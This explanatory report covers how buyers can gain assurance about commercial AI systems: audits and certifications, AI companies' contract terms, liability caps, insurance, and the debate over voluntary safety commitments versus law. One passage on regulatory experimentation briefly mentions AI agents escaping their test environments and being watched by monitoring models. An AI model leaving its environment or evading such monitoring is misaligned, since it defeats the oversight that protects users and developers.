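In the Services Agreement it introduced in May 2025, OpenAI stated that an independent auditor had evaluated the design and effectiveness of its security policies, procedures and controls. A customer could ask in writing for the latest audit report once a year but had to keep it confidential, so a business couldn't show the report to its own customers.

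The usual report of this kind is a SOC 2 report, which an accountant prepares using criteria from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. The accountant always examines security, and the company can add availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. For a Type 1 report, the accountant assesses whether the company had suitable controls on a particular date. For a Type 2 report, the accountant also checks whether the controls worked over a period of months, for example by checking whether the company closed the accounts of a sample of former employees on time.

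An accountant preparing an ordinary SOC 2 report examines how an AI company protects its systems and data. This matters to a manufacturer that uses the company's agent to order parts, because the manufacturer's prices and supplier contracts will pass through the company's computers. But the accountant doesn't have to find out whether the agent orders the right parts.

ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in 2023, sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities and routines an organisation uses to manage the risks of AI. Before certifying an organisation, an assessor checks that it has an AI policy, has put people in charge of it, assesses risks and effects on the public, keeps records, audits itself and corrects the faults it finds. Anthropic announced in January 2025 that it had obtained this certification.

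The standard for certifying a management system sets no maximum error rate and no level of danger at which a company must withhold a model. Suppose one company finds that its purchasing agent places a wrong order once in ten thousand attempts, and another finds that its agent does so once in fifty. Both could keep their certificates if each records the result, has a manager with the proper authority accept the risk, and sets a date to review it.

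The certificate can also remain in place while a company releases several new models between assessments, all under the same management system even if they behave quite differently. Buyers therefore need other evidence about the product. The certificate still has some value as evidence about the organisation, since a supplier with nobody responsible for AI risks is probably a worse choice than one that has at least written down who is responsible.

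In 2025, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up that also works on insurance for AI, introduced AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents. Its assessors review a company's controls and require technical tests of the agent, such as attempts to make it leak data or misuse its tools. Testers repeat these tests during the life of the certificate. A pass is some evidence of how the agent behaved, though only in the situations the testers tried.

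A certificate also may not cover the feature a buyer wants. OpenAI warned in its May 2025 agreement that beta services, early versions offered for trial, had not been through the same security measures and auditing as its other services. Companies often release new agent features as betas first, so the newest products may come with the least assurance.

### What the contracts promise

The contract is the only reassurance from an AI company that a customer can enforce through an arbitrator or court. The comparison below uses companies' published standard terms, though a large customer may be able to negotiate better ones.

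ConductAtlas, a website that archives companies' terms, last captured OpenAI's current Services Agreement in October 2026. The site's automated summary gives the same twelve-month limit on liability as the May 2025 version. Asterisks in the table mark details taken from the May 2025 version.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google Cloud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main agreement | Commercial Terms, effective 17 June 2025 | Services Agreement, effective 1 January 2026 | Cloud Terms of Service, latest recorded change October 2026 |
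| Copyright terms | In the main agreement | Service terms, 13 November 2026 | List of covered services, 22 April 2026 version |
| Training on business customers' data | Not allowed | Only if the customer explicitly agrees* | Restriction added in August 2023 |
| Copyright indemnity | Paid use | API and Enterprise customers | Paid use of listed products |
| Promise about quality | None; service provided "as is" | Service will match its documentation in all material respects* | Older Workspace terms warn of inaccurate output |
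| Limit on liability | Fees paid in the previous 12 months | Payments in the 12 months before the event | Main agreement limits the amount |

The dates come partly from ConductAtlas and partly from the companies. Google Cloud keeps a public log of changes to its terms, which shows customers when Google altered a section. Anthropic can change its standard terms 30 days after posting the new version, so a buyer that wants to keep a particular clause needs a signed agreement.

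#### Customers' data

The promises about data are among the clearest. Anthropic's clause reads, "Anthropic may not train models on Customer Content from Services." Customer content includes both what the customer sends and what the model generates in reply, so Anthropic can't train its models on a manufacturer's price lists, for example. OpenAI's May 2025 agreement contained a similar promise, with an exception for customers who explicitly agreed to training. Both companies also assign to the customer any rights they have in the output.

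Companies set different rules for deleting data. OpenAI agreed to delete customer content within thirty days of the agreement ending, unless the law required it to keep the data, the customer had agreed otherwise, or the content was connected with abuse. Anthropic must destroy a customer's confidential information promptly when asked, but may keep copies that the law requires or that remain in automated backups. Customers can easily confirm that these promises are in the contract, but it is much harder for them to verify from outside the company that the data has been deleted.

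Neither company promises much in its main agreement about reporting incidents. Under Anthropic's terms, customers must promptly tell the company if they think somebody has broken into their account. Anthropic must make reasonable efforts to give notice if it suspends the service, and a separate addendum covers personal data. The main terms don't require Anthropic to warn customers that a model has behaved dangerously elsewhere. If the same model emptied another company's purchasing account, for example, the manufacturer would have no right under those terms to be told.

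#### Copyright indemnities

An indemnity is a promise to pay someone's losses from a specified kind of claim. AI companies offer indemnities to business customers because their models learned from huge amounts of text and images, much of it copyrighted, and customers worried that copyright owners would sue them too.

If a manufacturer uses Claude to write its parts catalogue and a rival sues, claiming that the text copies its own, Anthropic promises to defend the manufacturer and pay any judgment against it. The promise covers claims about the model's output and its training data. Google Cloud describes its protection similarly, with one indemnity for training data and another for generated output. Microsoft announced a comparable promise in September 2023 and later extended it under the name Customer Copyright Commitment.

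These promises are valuable, partly because the Anthropic and OpenAI agreements exempt them from the normal limit on liability. But the exclusions remove much of the protection. Anthropic won't pay to the extent that a claim arises from changes the customer made to the output, from combining it with other material or from what the customer put into the prompt. It also excludes claims over patented inventions in the output and over trademarks used in trade. A manufacturer that pasted a rival's catalogue into the prompt and asked for something similar would have little protection.

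OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) list six exclusions. The indemnity doesn't apply where the customer:

1. knew, or should have known, that the output was infringing or likely to infringe;
2. disabled, ignored or failed to use relevant citation, filtering or safety features;
3. modified the output, or used it with products or services from elsewhere;
4. had no right to use the input or the files with which it customised the model;
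5. faces a trademark claim over its use of the output in trade;
6. got the infringing output from content in a third party's offering.

The third exclusion could matter more than a buyer expects, because almost every business edits what a model writes, and most put it into a document or website made with other software. Anthropic's version removes protection only "to the extent" that the claim arises from the change. OpenAI's version has no such phrase, so on a literal reading, a customer that corrected one sentence could lose protection for the whole text. An arbitrator might well reject that reading, but a careful buyer would ask OpenAI to change the wording first.

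The second exclusion is one of the few terms in these contracts that give customers a financial reason to use an AI system more safely, because a customer that turns off the filters may have to pay its own copyright damages. But the benefit depends on whether the filters are relevant to the claim, and the indemnity covers only intellectual property.

Google limits its indemnity by product. Law Insider's *Generated Output Clause Samples* reproduces a clause that restricts the indemnity to paid use, excluding free tiers and use covered by credits. Google's separate April 2026 list of covered services names generally available versions of Google models such as Gemini, Imagen and Veo. It doesn't include the partner models that Google Cloud also offers. A customer using a partner's model through Google should therefore find out which company, if either, will defend it.

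OpenAI and Google give customers less protection for pre-release products. OpenAI excludes beta services from its indemnities. Google's older terms, quoted in Synthedia's *Google Adds Broad Generative AI Indemnity*, gave no indemnity for products that were not yet generally available. In May 2026, Google clarified that when a finished product includes a pre-release component, Google's unrelated commitments still cover the rest of the product.

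#### Quality and responsibility for agents

The companies promise much less about whether their models will work properly. Anthropic supplies its services "as is" and disclaims any warranty that their output is accurate, complete or free of errors. Customers must decide whether an output suits their purpose and whether a person should review it first. They must also warn their own users to check factual claims before relying on them.

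In its May 2025 agreement, OpenAI went slightly further and promised that the service would match its documentation in all material respects. A customer could rely on that promise if the documentation described a function that didn't exist. The promise would help much less if the function existed but the model chose the wrong supplier, because OpenAI expressly did not guarantee accurate content. The customer was solely responsible for evaluating output and for every use of it.

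The November 2026 Service terms apply the same approach to sensitive professions. OpenAI sells ChatGPT for Healthcare, yet under its general terms its services "are not intended for use in the diagnosis or treatment of any health condition". In the healthcare clause, OpenAI tells users to verify information and not to rely mainly on the output when making decisions about a patient. This is sensible medical advice, but it also makes it harder for a clinic to blame OpenAI if a doctor does rely on the output.

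OpenAI's terms for its agent features, some of which it calls dots, make users responsible for the actions an agent takes and the content it shares on their behalf. Users decide what access and authority to give the agent, and they must give it clear instructions, set suitable limits and review what it does. They are also responsible for its transactions and must take up any mistaken purchase with the bank.

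There is a good argument for giving customers some of this responsibility. OpenAI can't know that a manufacturer has let an agent spend millions, and the manufacturer could have required a person to approve large orders. But the customer can't inspect the model's training or predict every strange thing it may do. OpenAI knows far more about those risks, yet the contract leaves most of the cost with the customer.

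Google also introduced terms for agentic AI services in April 2025 and added a definition of those services in early 2026. ConductAtlas reports that in October 2026 Google extended its usage restrictions to AI agents, barring customers from using them for high-risk activities and emergency calls, among other things. The change clarifies the limits on customers' use of agents but doesn't make Google responsible for what the agents do.

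#### Losing access to the service

A business may also want to know that an AI system will remain available, but Anthropic can end its standard agreement for any reason with 30 days' notice. It can suspend access immediately if it reasonably believes there is a risk to the service, if the customer has broken the rules, or if the law prohibits it from continuing.

Anthropic can also suspend a customer if providing the service would become materially more expensive. In each case it accepts no liability for the customer's losses. After the US government restricted sales of Mythos 5 and Fable 5 in June 2026, a customer on these terms whose work stopped would have had little prospect of compensation from Anthropic.

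### A worked example

Suppose the manufacturer pays an AI company $600,000 a year, in monthly instalments of $50,000. One weekend its purchasing agent misreads a set of emails and spends $3 million on parts that the factory doesn't need and can't return. The factory then stands idle for lack of the right parts and loses $2 million in profit, bringing the total loss to $5 million.

Under Anthropic's standard terms, the manufacturer must first show that Anthropic is legally responsible. This may be the hardest step, because the service came without a warranty and the manufacturer had agreed to evaluate the output before using it. If the manufacturer can't show that Anthropic broke the contract or was negligent, it gets no compensation.

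Even if it can, Anthropic excludes indirect losses, including lost profits, so the customer could not recover the $2 million from the idle factory. The cost of the unwanted parts may count as a direct loss, although Anthropic's lawyers would probably dispute that too.

The liability cap then limits how much of the remaining $3 million the manufacturer can recover. Anthropic owes no more than the fees the customer paid in the previous twelve months, so the manufacturer can recover at most $600,000, or 12 per cent of its whole loss. The cap applies to negligence and product liability as well as breach of contract, which makes it harder to avoid by bringing a different kind of claim.

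A new customer could recover less, because OpenAI's May 2025 wording capped liability at the amount paid during the twelve months before the event. If the agent failed after three monthly payments totalling $150,000, the manufacturer could recover no more than 3 per cent of its loss.

The cap in that OpenAI agreement didn't apply to gross negligence, which roughly means an extreme failure to take care, or to wilful misconduct. If OpenAI had known that an agent was placing huge false orders and had kept selling it without a warning, the manufacturer might have claimed the full $5 million. Anthropic's terms have no matching exception, though their limits apply only as far as the law allows.

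Under the same OpenAI agreement, a customer could claim indirect losses if OpenAI broke its security promises or leaked confidential information, but this exception didn't remove the cap. If a leak of a manufacturer's prices cost it $5 million in future sales, the manufacturer could have recovered at most twelve months' payments unless one of the other exceptions applied.

The copyright indemnity does not help with the spare parts claim, because nobody alleges that the agent copied anything. If the manufacturer had instead lost a $5 million copyright case over its catalogue, and none of the exclusions applied, Anthropic would have owed the full judgment.

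| What happened | Most the manufacturer could recover | Share of the $5 million |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's mistake, after a full year of payments | $600,000 | 12% |
| Agent's mistake, after three monthly payments | $150,000 | 3% |
| Agent's mistake, with only lost profits | Nothing | 0% |
| Agent's mistake, with gross negligence under OpenAI's 2025 terms | $5 million | 100% |
| Copyright judgment, with no exclusion | $5 million | 100% |

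OpenAI's May 2025 agreement required a customer to cover OpenAI's losses from third-party claims related to the customer's application. If one of the suppliers had sued OpenAI over the false orders, OpenAI could have made the manufacturer pay those losses, and the cap didn't apply to that obligation either. Anthropic asks for similar protection against a narrower range of claims, mainly those connected with the customer's data or a breach of Anthropic's usage rules.

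Any dispute would probably go to arbitration, a binding process outside the ordinary courts. Under Anthropic's terms, a single arbitrator hears the case, in San Francisco for American customers and in Dublin for European ones. Both sides give up a jury trial and the right to join a class action. Arbitration is usually private, so other manufacturers using the same agent may never learn of the case.

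### Insurance

Insurance could fill some of the gap between the $600,000 and the $5 million. Many older business policies didn't mention AI, which left customers and insurers to argue over whether a loss was covered.

Some insurers have tried to settle whether their policies cover AI by excluding it. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, prepared optional generative AI exclusions that insurers can add to general liability policies from January 2026. W. R. Berkley, an American insurer, drafted a much broader exclusion for several kinds of professional and management cover. A customer whose insurer adopts such wording may have less protection than before it bought the AI system.

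Other companies sell insurance designed for AI. Munich Re, a large German reinsurer, has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018. Armilla, a Canadian company, began offering AI liability cover backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London in 2025. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company combines insurance with assessments under AIUC-1.

Insurance against poor performance usually needs an agreed measure of normal performance. An insurer might test an AI customer service agent, find that it answers 96 per cent of questions correctly, and agree to pay for certain losses if the figure falls below 90 per cent. This works best for tasks repeated many times in much the same way. A measure is harder to agree on when the risk is a rare failure, such as one disastrous purchase after ten thousand good ones.

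The manufacturer also needs to check whose losses the policy covers. Liability insurance covers claims that others make against the policyholder. It might pay a supplier harmed by the false orders, but it wouldn't normally reimburse the manufacturer for its own $3 million of useless parts. To recover that money, the manufacturer would need cover for its own financial losses, worded to include foolish actions by an authorised agent. Many crime and cyber policies are designed for theft and break-ins, so they may not apply here, where nobody stole anything.

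Insurers have a reason to investigate safety, since they lose money if they insure a bad system too cheaply. They can refuse cover, charge more or require a person to approve large payments. But a policy with a $1 million limit gives the insurer little reason to worry about harm far beyond that amount, including the catastrophic harms that most concern governments.

### Private users

Someone using a chatbot at home gets much less reassurance than the manufacturer. They can read the same system card and usage policy but can't normally ask for the confidential audit report or negotiate the contract. Anthropic's promise not to train on customer content appears in its commercial terms, which don't cover consumer accounts.

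The copyright promises are also mostly for paying businesses. JD Supra's *Anthropic Joins the Party, Offers Copyright Shield to Enterprise AI Customers* notes that they generally don't extend to people who use free versions. If a student publishes a story written with a free chatbot and an author sues, the student will probably have to find their own lawyer.

The financial limits are very low. OpenAI caps its liability to private users at $100 or what they paid in the past twelve months, whichever is greater. Google's consumer terms, as quoted by ConductAtlas, set the same kind of cap, but with $200 instead of $100. Under those caps, someone who lost $20,000 because of bad tax advice from a free chatbot could claim at most $100 from OpenAI or $200 from Google, if they could establish a claim at all. Google's limit doesn't apply to gross negligence or wilful misconduct.

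OpenAI's *Europe Terms of Use* apply in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom, while people elsewhere get a different contract that includes arbitration. Consumer law in Europe can override unfair terms, so a European user may have rights that don't appear in the terms they accepted.

Companies protect minors mainly through controls in the product and conditions on who may use it. In September 2025, OpenAI introduced parental controls for ChatGPT that let a parent link their account to a teenager's and restrict some features. Its May 2025 business agreement barred customers from letting minors use its services without consent from a parent or guardian, so a tutoring company that built an app on OpenAI's models had to get that consent itself.

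Anthropic's *U.S. K-12 Terms of Service* are a contract between the company and a school or school district, so pupils who use the system are not parties to it. If the system gave a child harmful advice, the family would probably have to rely on the school to act or on general law.

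## The case for relying on companies' own commitments

Some people think voluntary commitments are a better way to make AI safe than detailed laws, at least for now. They include the Trump administration, some of the executives who signed the White House Accord, and analysts at the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. They disagree about how dangerous AI is, but all want the companies that build frontier models to work out most of the safety rules themselves.

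After the signing of the Accord, President Trump said of AI companies, "They're going to police themselves", according to The Korea Times' *Trump touts AI boss pledge to self-regulate* (2026). CBS News' *Trump and major AI executives sign "morally binding" voluntary controls* (2026) reports that he also called the Accord "almost like a constitution". Trump sees AI as a race with China that only one country can win, so a rule that slows American companies could make the United States lose. David Sacks, his former AI adviser, told him that even June's voluntary testing order would slow innovation. CGTN (2026) quotes Sacks as writing that "unnecessary regulation is the biggest threat to innovation in America".

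Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, who signed the Accord, said it was meant to assure customers that AI "works in the way that we intend", and called it a starting point for industry-wide standards. Sam Altman, whose company OpenAI also signed, asked for a "lighter touch regulatory stance" in an interview quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Of course the government should regulate AI* (2026). He acknowledged that this would let some harm through, arguing that the world should "accept some bad things happening for the benefits of this technology".

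Not everyone who signed the Accord thinks it is enough. In June, Dario Amodei of Anthropic had called for binding regulation, and on the day he signed, he said the way to address the risks was "still under discussion".

Cato also welcomes the Accord with reservations. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, Londono (2026) considers it a positive step in many ways and a path towards a standard for self-regulation. But he thinks it leaves important questions unanswered, including what the government's role should be. Elsewhere, he describes a light touch as "avoiding rigid rules that could smother a fast-moving technology" before people fully understand its benefits.

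### Why companies might write better rules

One argument is that AI developers should write the safety rules, because writing useful rules requires knowing how models fail, and the developers' employees know the most about this. They can see the training data, the logs and the failed experiments. City Journal's *A Roadmap for Sensible AI Regulation* goes further and claims that nobody in government can or should try to work out how to regulate AI.

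The premise is mostly right. CAISI is too small to write detailed rules for every company. But government scientists know more than the companies about some dangers, such as nerve agents. The company that understands a model best may also have the most to gain from releasing it early.

Another argument is that detailed rules go out of date quickly. Congress or an agency can take years to write a rule, while companies replace their best models within months. A rule that names a particular test may therefore apply to a kind of model that nobody uses any more. Gary Marchant, a law professor, calls this the "pacing problem". BBB National Programs, an American organisation that runs self-regulation schemes, has promoted his work on it at its events.

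Old or badly designed rules can also make things more dangerous. The Cato Institute's *Nuclear Power Regulation* gives the example of security checks that keep intruders out of nuclear plants but delayed experts who needed to get in during the Three Mile Island accident. However, voluntary commitments age too. The models that the 2023 White House commitments cited as examples of the frontier are long out of date.

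Voluntary agreements have a clearer advantage in speed. Governments can take years to negotiate and ratify a treaty, but companies and governments produced the Accord and the Paris Call within six weeks of each other. The Seoul commitments covered companies from the United States, Europe, the Middle East and Asia, which no single country's law could have done so easily. If a danger might arrive within a year, a pledge may be the only measure available in time. But companies can sign quickly partly because they promise so little. AI Central's blog post *Incumbent Advantage* points out that the Accord commits its signatories to less than they had publicly demanded that same month.

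Voluntary rules also leave room to experiment. Nobody yet knows the best way to stop an AI agent from leaving its test environment. One company might restrict its network access, another might have a second model monitor the agent, and a third might train the agent differently. If a law required the first method, companies would have less reason to try the others. Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor quoted in AP's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*, says the innovation worth protecting includes work on making models safer. But the industry will learn from these experiments only if companies tell each other what failed.

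The last economic argument is that the fixed costs of regulation weigh most on small companies. Suppose a law required audits and paperwork costing $10 million a year. That would be 0.1 per cent of revenue for a company that earns $10 billion, but 10 per cent for one that earns $100 million. The law might drive the smaller company out of business and leave customers with fewer suppliers. Truth on the Market's *Guardrails, Not Roadblocks* similarly argues that the combined burdens of state laws could hold back competition.

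AI Central uses this argument against the Accord. The signatories already have safety teams and board committees, so if Congress later made the Accord's four layers compulsory, smaller rivals would bear most of the new cost. Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection and competition agency, has described the large laboratories' safety campaign as an attempt to build a moat against competitors. Fixed costs are therefore a better reason to keep rules cheap for small companies than to let the largest companies write them.

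The most important argument for self-regulation is about reputation:

1. The public tends to judge AI companies together, so a disaster at one would damage them all.
2. Each company therefore has a financial reason to care how safely the others work.
3. Companies also have the expertise to recognise carelessness in one another.
4. So they have both the motive and the ability to police each other without a law.

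If this is right, competitors would enforce a minimum safety standard on one another, because the worst performer would threaten everyone else's business. The best evidence for this comes from the American nuclear industry.

### The nuclear industry after Three Mile Island

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down after a fairly minor cooling fault. Investigators blamed poor emergency training and confusing instruments and alarms. The accident had very minor effects on public health, but public support for nuclear power fell from 69 per cent in 1977 to 46 per cent in 1979, according to Live Science's *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe*. Companies with no connection to the plant suffered along with its owner.

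In December 1979 the nuclear power industry set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), though no law required it to. In KPBS's *What can nuclear power's past tell us about AI safety?*, David Victor, a professor at the University of California, San Diego, says the operators did so because they realised that the industry was no better than its worst performer. The title of *Hostages of Each Other*, the political scientist Joseph Rees's 1994 history of the institute, comes from the same idea.

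INPO's main tool was peer review. Its teams visited every plant and included experienced staff from other companies, who knew what a well-run control room looked like and where a badly run plant might hide its problems. An operator from another plant could watch the staff practise an emergency procedure and notice that they didn't understand it, while a paper inspection might confirm only that the procedure existed.

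INPO then graded each plant and showed the grades to the chief executives of all the operating companies at a private meeting. An executive whose plant got a bad grade had to face the people whose businesses he was putting at risk. INPO kept its reports confidential, which made it easier for staff to admit mistakes but meant that the public couldn't read them.

Insurance gave the operators another reason to cooperate. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which limits liability for nuclear accidents, operators came to share the cost of a major accident at any one plant. Jack Devanney, a writer who strongly prefers INPO to the government regulator, says this made the plants "the effective insurers of each other". The operators also own a mutual insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which has close links to INPO. INPO membership is voluntary in theory, but Devanney argues that insurance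 would be nearly impossible for a plant to get without it.

Rees concluded that self-regulation had been remarkably effective. He called it "communitarian regulation", meaning that the operators formed a community with shared standards and put pressure on members who fell short. A more recent study, *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), also judges INPO unusually effective and finds that it substantially raised the safety floor across the industry. Victor adds in the Los Angeles Times (*There's precedent for regulating AI. Look to nuclear power*, 2026) that INPO improved the plants' economic performance and inspired a global version. He sits on INPO's advisory board, so he isn't neutral, but the other two assessments are also favorable.

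INPO's share of the improvement is harder to establish. After the accident the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, also created a separate enforcement office. The Nation's *After Three Mile Island* emphasises the tougher rules and enforcement of those years. *Uranium Triangle* (2022) finds evidence that plants became safer because the industry lost the friendly political and regulatory treatment it had enjoyed since the 1950s. Since the self-regulation and the government pressure overlapped, the history can't show what INPO would have achieved alone.

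### How far AI resembles nuclear power

The biggest difference is that INPO had a regulator behind it, the NRC, which could close a plant and typically kept two inspectors at each one. In 1987 the NRC shut down the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO had already criticised how the company ran the plant, but this had not fixed the problems. *Trump has undermined the agency* (Nilsen, 2026) quotes an NRC employee as saying that federal inspectors had "found stuff the plants did not find", including significant safety problems.

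*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* calls the power to revoke licences an important recourse when pressure from other companies fails. It also reports the argument that the industry keeps regulating itself partly for fear of stricter government rules. City Journal quotes Aram Gavoor, a law professor who favours self-regulation, as saying companies govern themselves "in part to stave off federal or state intervention".

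This creates a problem for the Trump administration's version of the case. On the day of the signing, Trump promised never to "stifle" AI. If companies believe him, they have less reason to regulate themselves. Victor thinks AI's biggest problem may be that the government can no longer credibly threaten to intervene.

The administration has since sounded tougher. In October Jay Clayton, who leads Trump's task force on AI, said that Americans wanted the government to be "the cop on the beat". According to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026), the task force is considering mandatory incident reports. It should send its recommendations to the president by early February 2027. A real threat of such requirements would make AI resemble the nuclear industry more closely, but would also move the administration away from pure self-policing.

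INPO also dealt with a small and stable group of operators. They all needed a federal licence, so INPO knew whom to recruit, and for decades they all joined. But Futurism's *There's a Glaring Safety Problem With Nuclear Energy Startups* reports that only one of nine new nuclear start-ups has joined INPO. This weakens the reputation argument, because the newcomers could ruin public trust as easily as the old operators could.

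Frontier AI is also a small industry, and the six companies that signed the Accord could probably inspect each other if they wanted to. But DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI are outside the group and don't depend on American public opinion in the same way. Someone who downloads an open-weight model doesn't need a licence or an insurer. AI companies also have no shared fund through which one pays for another's accident.

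Nuclear technology also changes slowly. The average American plant is about 42 years old, so an inspector who learned about a faulty valve at one plant could check other plants for the same fault for years. An AI inspector might spend months learning how a model behaves, only for the company to replace it. Live Science adds that nuclear material is easier to count than algorithms, and a nuclear plant is harder to hide than a copy of a model.

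Electricity companies mostly served their own regions, so they could show each other their methods without losing many customers. AI companies compete directly and guard their methods closely. Victor expects few of them to lend key employees to inspect a rival, and suggests hiring outside engineers instead.

### Objections and replies

Critics object that nothing forces the companies to keep their word. A former US national security official makes this point in Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, noting that the signatories wrote only that they "believe" each company "should" install the controls, a pledge so loosely worded that it would be hard for any of them to break.

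Defenders reply that existing law can punish a company that misleads the public about its safety practices. *Those AI commitments from the tech companies aren't just voluntary*, written about an earlier set of pledges, argues that the FTC can find ways to enforce them and probably will. This reply works well for specific promises. If a company claimed to have hired an external auditor but had not, the FTC could point to a false statement. The FTC would have much more trouble with a company that merely failed to do what the company believed it should.

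Many people also distrust companies that set and mark their own tests. Elon Musk answered that the executives had agreed to grade "each other's homework", which he thought was much better than each company grading its own. INPO works roughly that way, but under the Accord he signed, each company hires its own auditor and no company inspects a rival.

Some supporters of self-regulation would fix this with an independent body. In *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, Gadinis (2026) wants independent standards and auditing instead of a regulator that the White House controls. Mark Meador, an FTC commissioner, says that self-regulation needs a neutral third party with industry support and enough authority to act on complaints, including by referring them to the FTC (AdExchanger, *Hot Takes From FTC Commissioner Mark Meador*). The Accord creates no such body. In a Cato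 Institute press statement, *Cato’s Londoño*, Londoño makes a related complaint about the government's unpublished framework for testing models, arguing that a voluntary framework nobody can read won't reassure anyone.

Another objection is that people will be harmed while regulators wait for experience. The Los Angeles Times columnist who quoted Altman lists cases in which regulators acted late. Doctors had identified black lung disease among coal miners by the mid-19th century, for example, but the federal government did not regulate coal dust until 1969. Altman replies that the benefits of AI justify some harm. That might persuade people when the harm comes from a faulty customer service agent, but it is much less persuasive for an engineered pathogen, because the victims may never have used the product and no later rule could undo the damage.

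Defenders of voluntary commitments can also say that regulators make mistakes. The Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, once found that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had yet to verify 389 high-priority safety improvements that nuclear operators claimed to have made (POGO's *Who the Hell Is Regulating Who?*). Legal requirements and voluntary promises both do little good if nobody checks them, so this argument only puts the two on equal terms.

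### What this view predicts

If companies' own commitments can set a common floor, we should expect the six signatories to meet all the Accord's deadlines, including the loosely worded one for board committees. We should also expect them to write one shared minimum standard, make it stricter after serious incidents without waiting for a law, and press companies that fall behind. Other large developers should join because staying out has become a serious disadvantage.

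The hardest test is whether a company keeps a promise that hurts its business while a rival is catching up. In September, OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, which had failed the company's internal safety requirements. This is some evidence that companies can keep such promises. It would be stronger evidence if OpenAI held to the decision after a competitor released a similar model.

The view would be weaker if companies relaxed their promises when competition increased, or if their auditors approved controls that later failed in obvious ways. It would also be weaker if signatories stayed silent when one of them broke the agreement, which would suggest that they don't feel like hostages of each other. If companies improve their safety practices mainly when a government threatens to act, that would support Victor's version of self-regulation, which needs a credible regulator in the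 background, over Trump's.

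## The case for turning voluntary practice into law

Some people value voluntary commitments mainly as preparation for law. In their view, companies try out safety practices, outsiders see which ones work, and legislators then require those of every large developer, including any that would never have volunteered. The White House Accord allows for this when it mentions codifying its steps "over time".

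OpenAI wants Congress to make national AI safety rules mandatory. On 9 September 2026, its chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, wrote that the use of AI to speed up AI development "demands more than voluntary commitments", according to The Business Times' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules*. He asked for testing standards, independent assessments, cybersecurity protections and mandatory incident reporting for the most advanced systems. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*, adds that the company wanted systems to pass evaluations before deployment.

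OpenAI's call for regulation was a reversal. NDTV's *In Shift, OpenAI Calls For US Regulations On Most Powerful AI Models* reports that the company had resisted regulation and had lobbied against some of the four California bills it now endorsed. Twenty days later it signed the voluntary Accord, which is compatible with its call for regulation because Lehane wanted voluntary standards to supplement government oversight. But Diario TI's *OpenAI pide reglas federales obligatorias para la seguridad de la IA avanzada* (2026) notes that he named no federal bill, so OpenAI could still oppose any particular bill that Congress writes.

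Anthropic endorsed a specific law, California's SB 53, in September 2025, according to La Nación's *Artificial Intelligence Act*. The company would have preferred federal rules but said AI development wouldn't stop while Washington looked for a consensus. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, thinks it would make a good national standard (Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026)).

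*Trust but Verify*, a report by Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, argues that legislators face an evidence dilemma. If they regulate too early, they may lock in rules that don't work, but if they wait, they may leave people exposed to serious harm. The report presents SB 53 as a way out of this dilemma. Companies have much of the expertise, so they design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them. Public bodies then check the companies' claims, and legislators use the findings to write later laws.

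### One promise, from Seoul to California

At the AI Seoul Summit in 2024, companies promised to publish safety frameworks and to hold back any model whose risks they couldn't bring below their own thresholds. Many then wrote the pledge into company policy, which made it more specific but left it voluntary.

California's first attempt to go further, Senator Wiener's SB 1047, would have required developers to be able to shut their models down completely and put duties on companies that supply computing power. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024 and asked a group of experts for advice. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) recommended an approach of "trust but verify". In July 2025 Wiener expanded a more modest bill, SB 53, to follow that advice, as he announced in *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*. Newsom signed it on 29 September,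 and it took effect on 1 January 2026.

According to the findings at the start of California's SB 53 (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025), major developers had already made safety frameworks "an industry best practice", but some weren't reporting enough, or consistently enough, to protect the public. The legislature therefore made the practice compulsory.

A "large frontier developer" must now "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework. The term means a company that has trained, or started training, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. The framework must describe the company's approach to ten subjects, including its thresholds for catastrophic risk, its safeguards, its use of outside assessors, and the dangers of using a model internally before release.

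Suppose a company's framework promises that outside biologists will test any model that might help someone make a pathogen. If the company skips the test because a rival is about to release a similar model, it violates California's SB 53 as well as its own policy. The state's Attorney General can sue it for a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on the severity.

Only the Attorney General can sue for that penalty, so people the model harms cannot. The Attorney General also has to find out about the missing test. To help with this, the law protects employees who work on serious safety risks if they report a violation, and it requires larger companies to give them an anonymous way to raise concerns internally. A company also breaks the law if it makes a materially false statement about following its framework, unless it made the statement reasonably and in good faith.

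The maximum penalty, $1 million, is small for companies of this size. A developer with revenue of $10 billion a year takes in that much in less than an hour. Late amendments cut the maximum from $10 million, according to a California Legislature analysis. A lawsuit might still do more damage than the fine, since customers and investors would learn from it that the company had broken its own safety policy.

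A company can also avoid the penalty by changing the policy first. It must publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days, but nobody has to approve the justification. On a literal reading, the company could drop the biologists on 1 March, release the model on 10 March and explain the change on 31 March. It would have to publish a summary of its risk assessments with the model, so an attentive reader might notice the change sooner.

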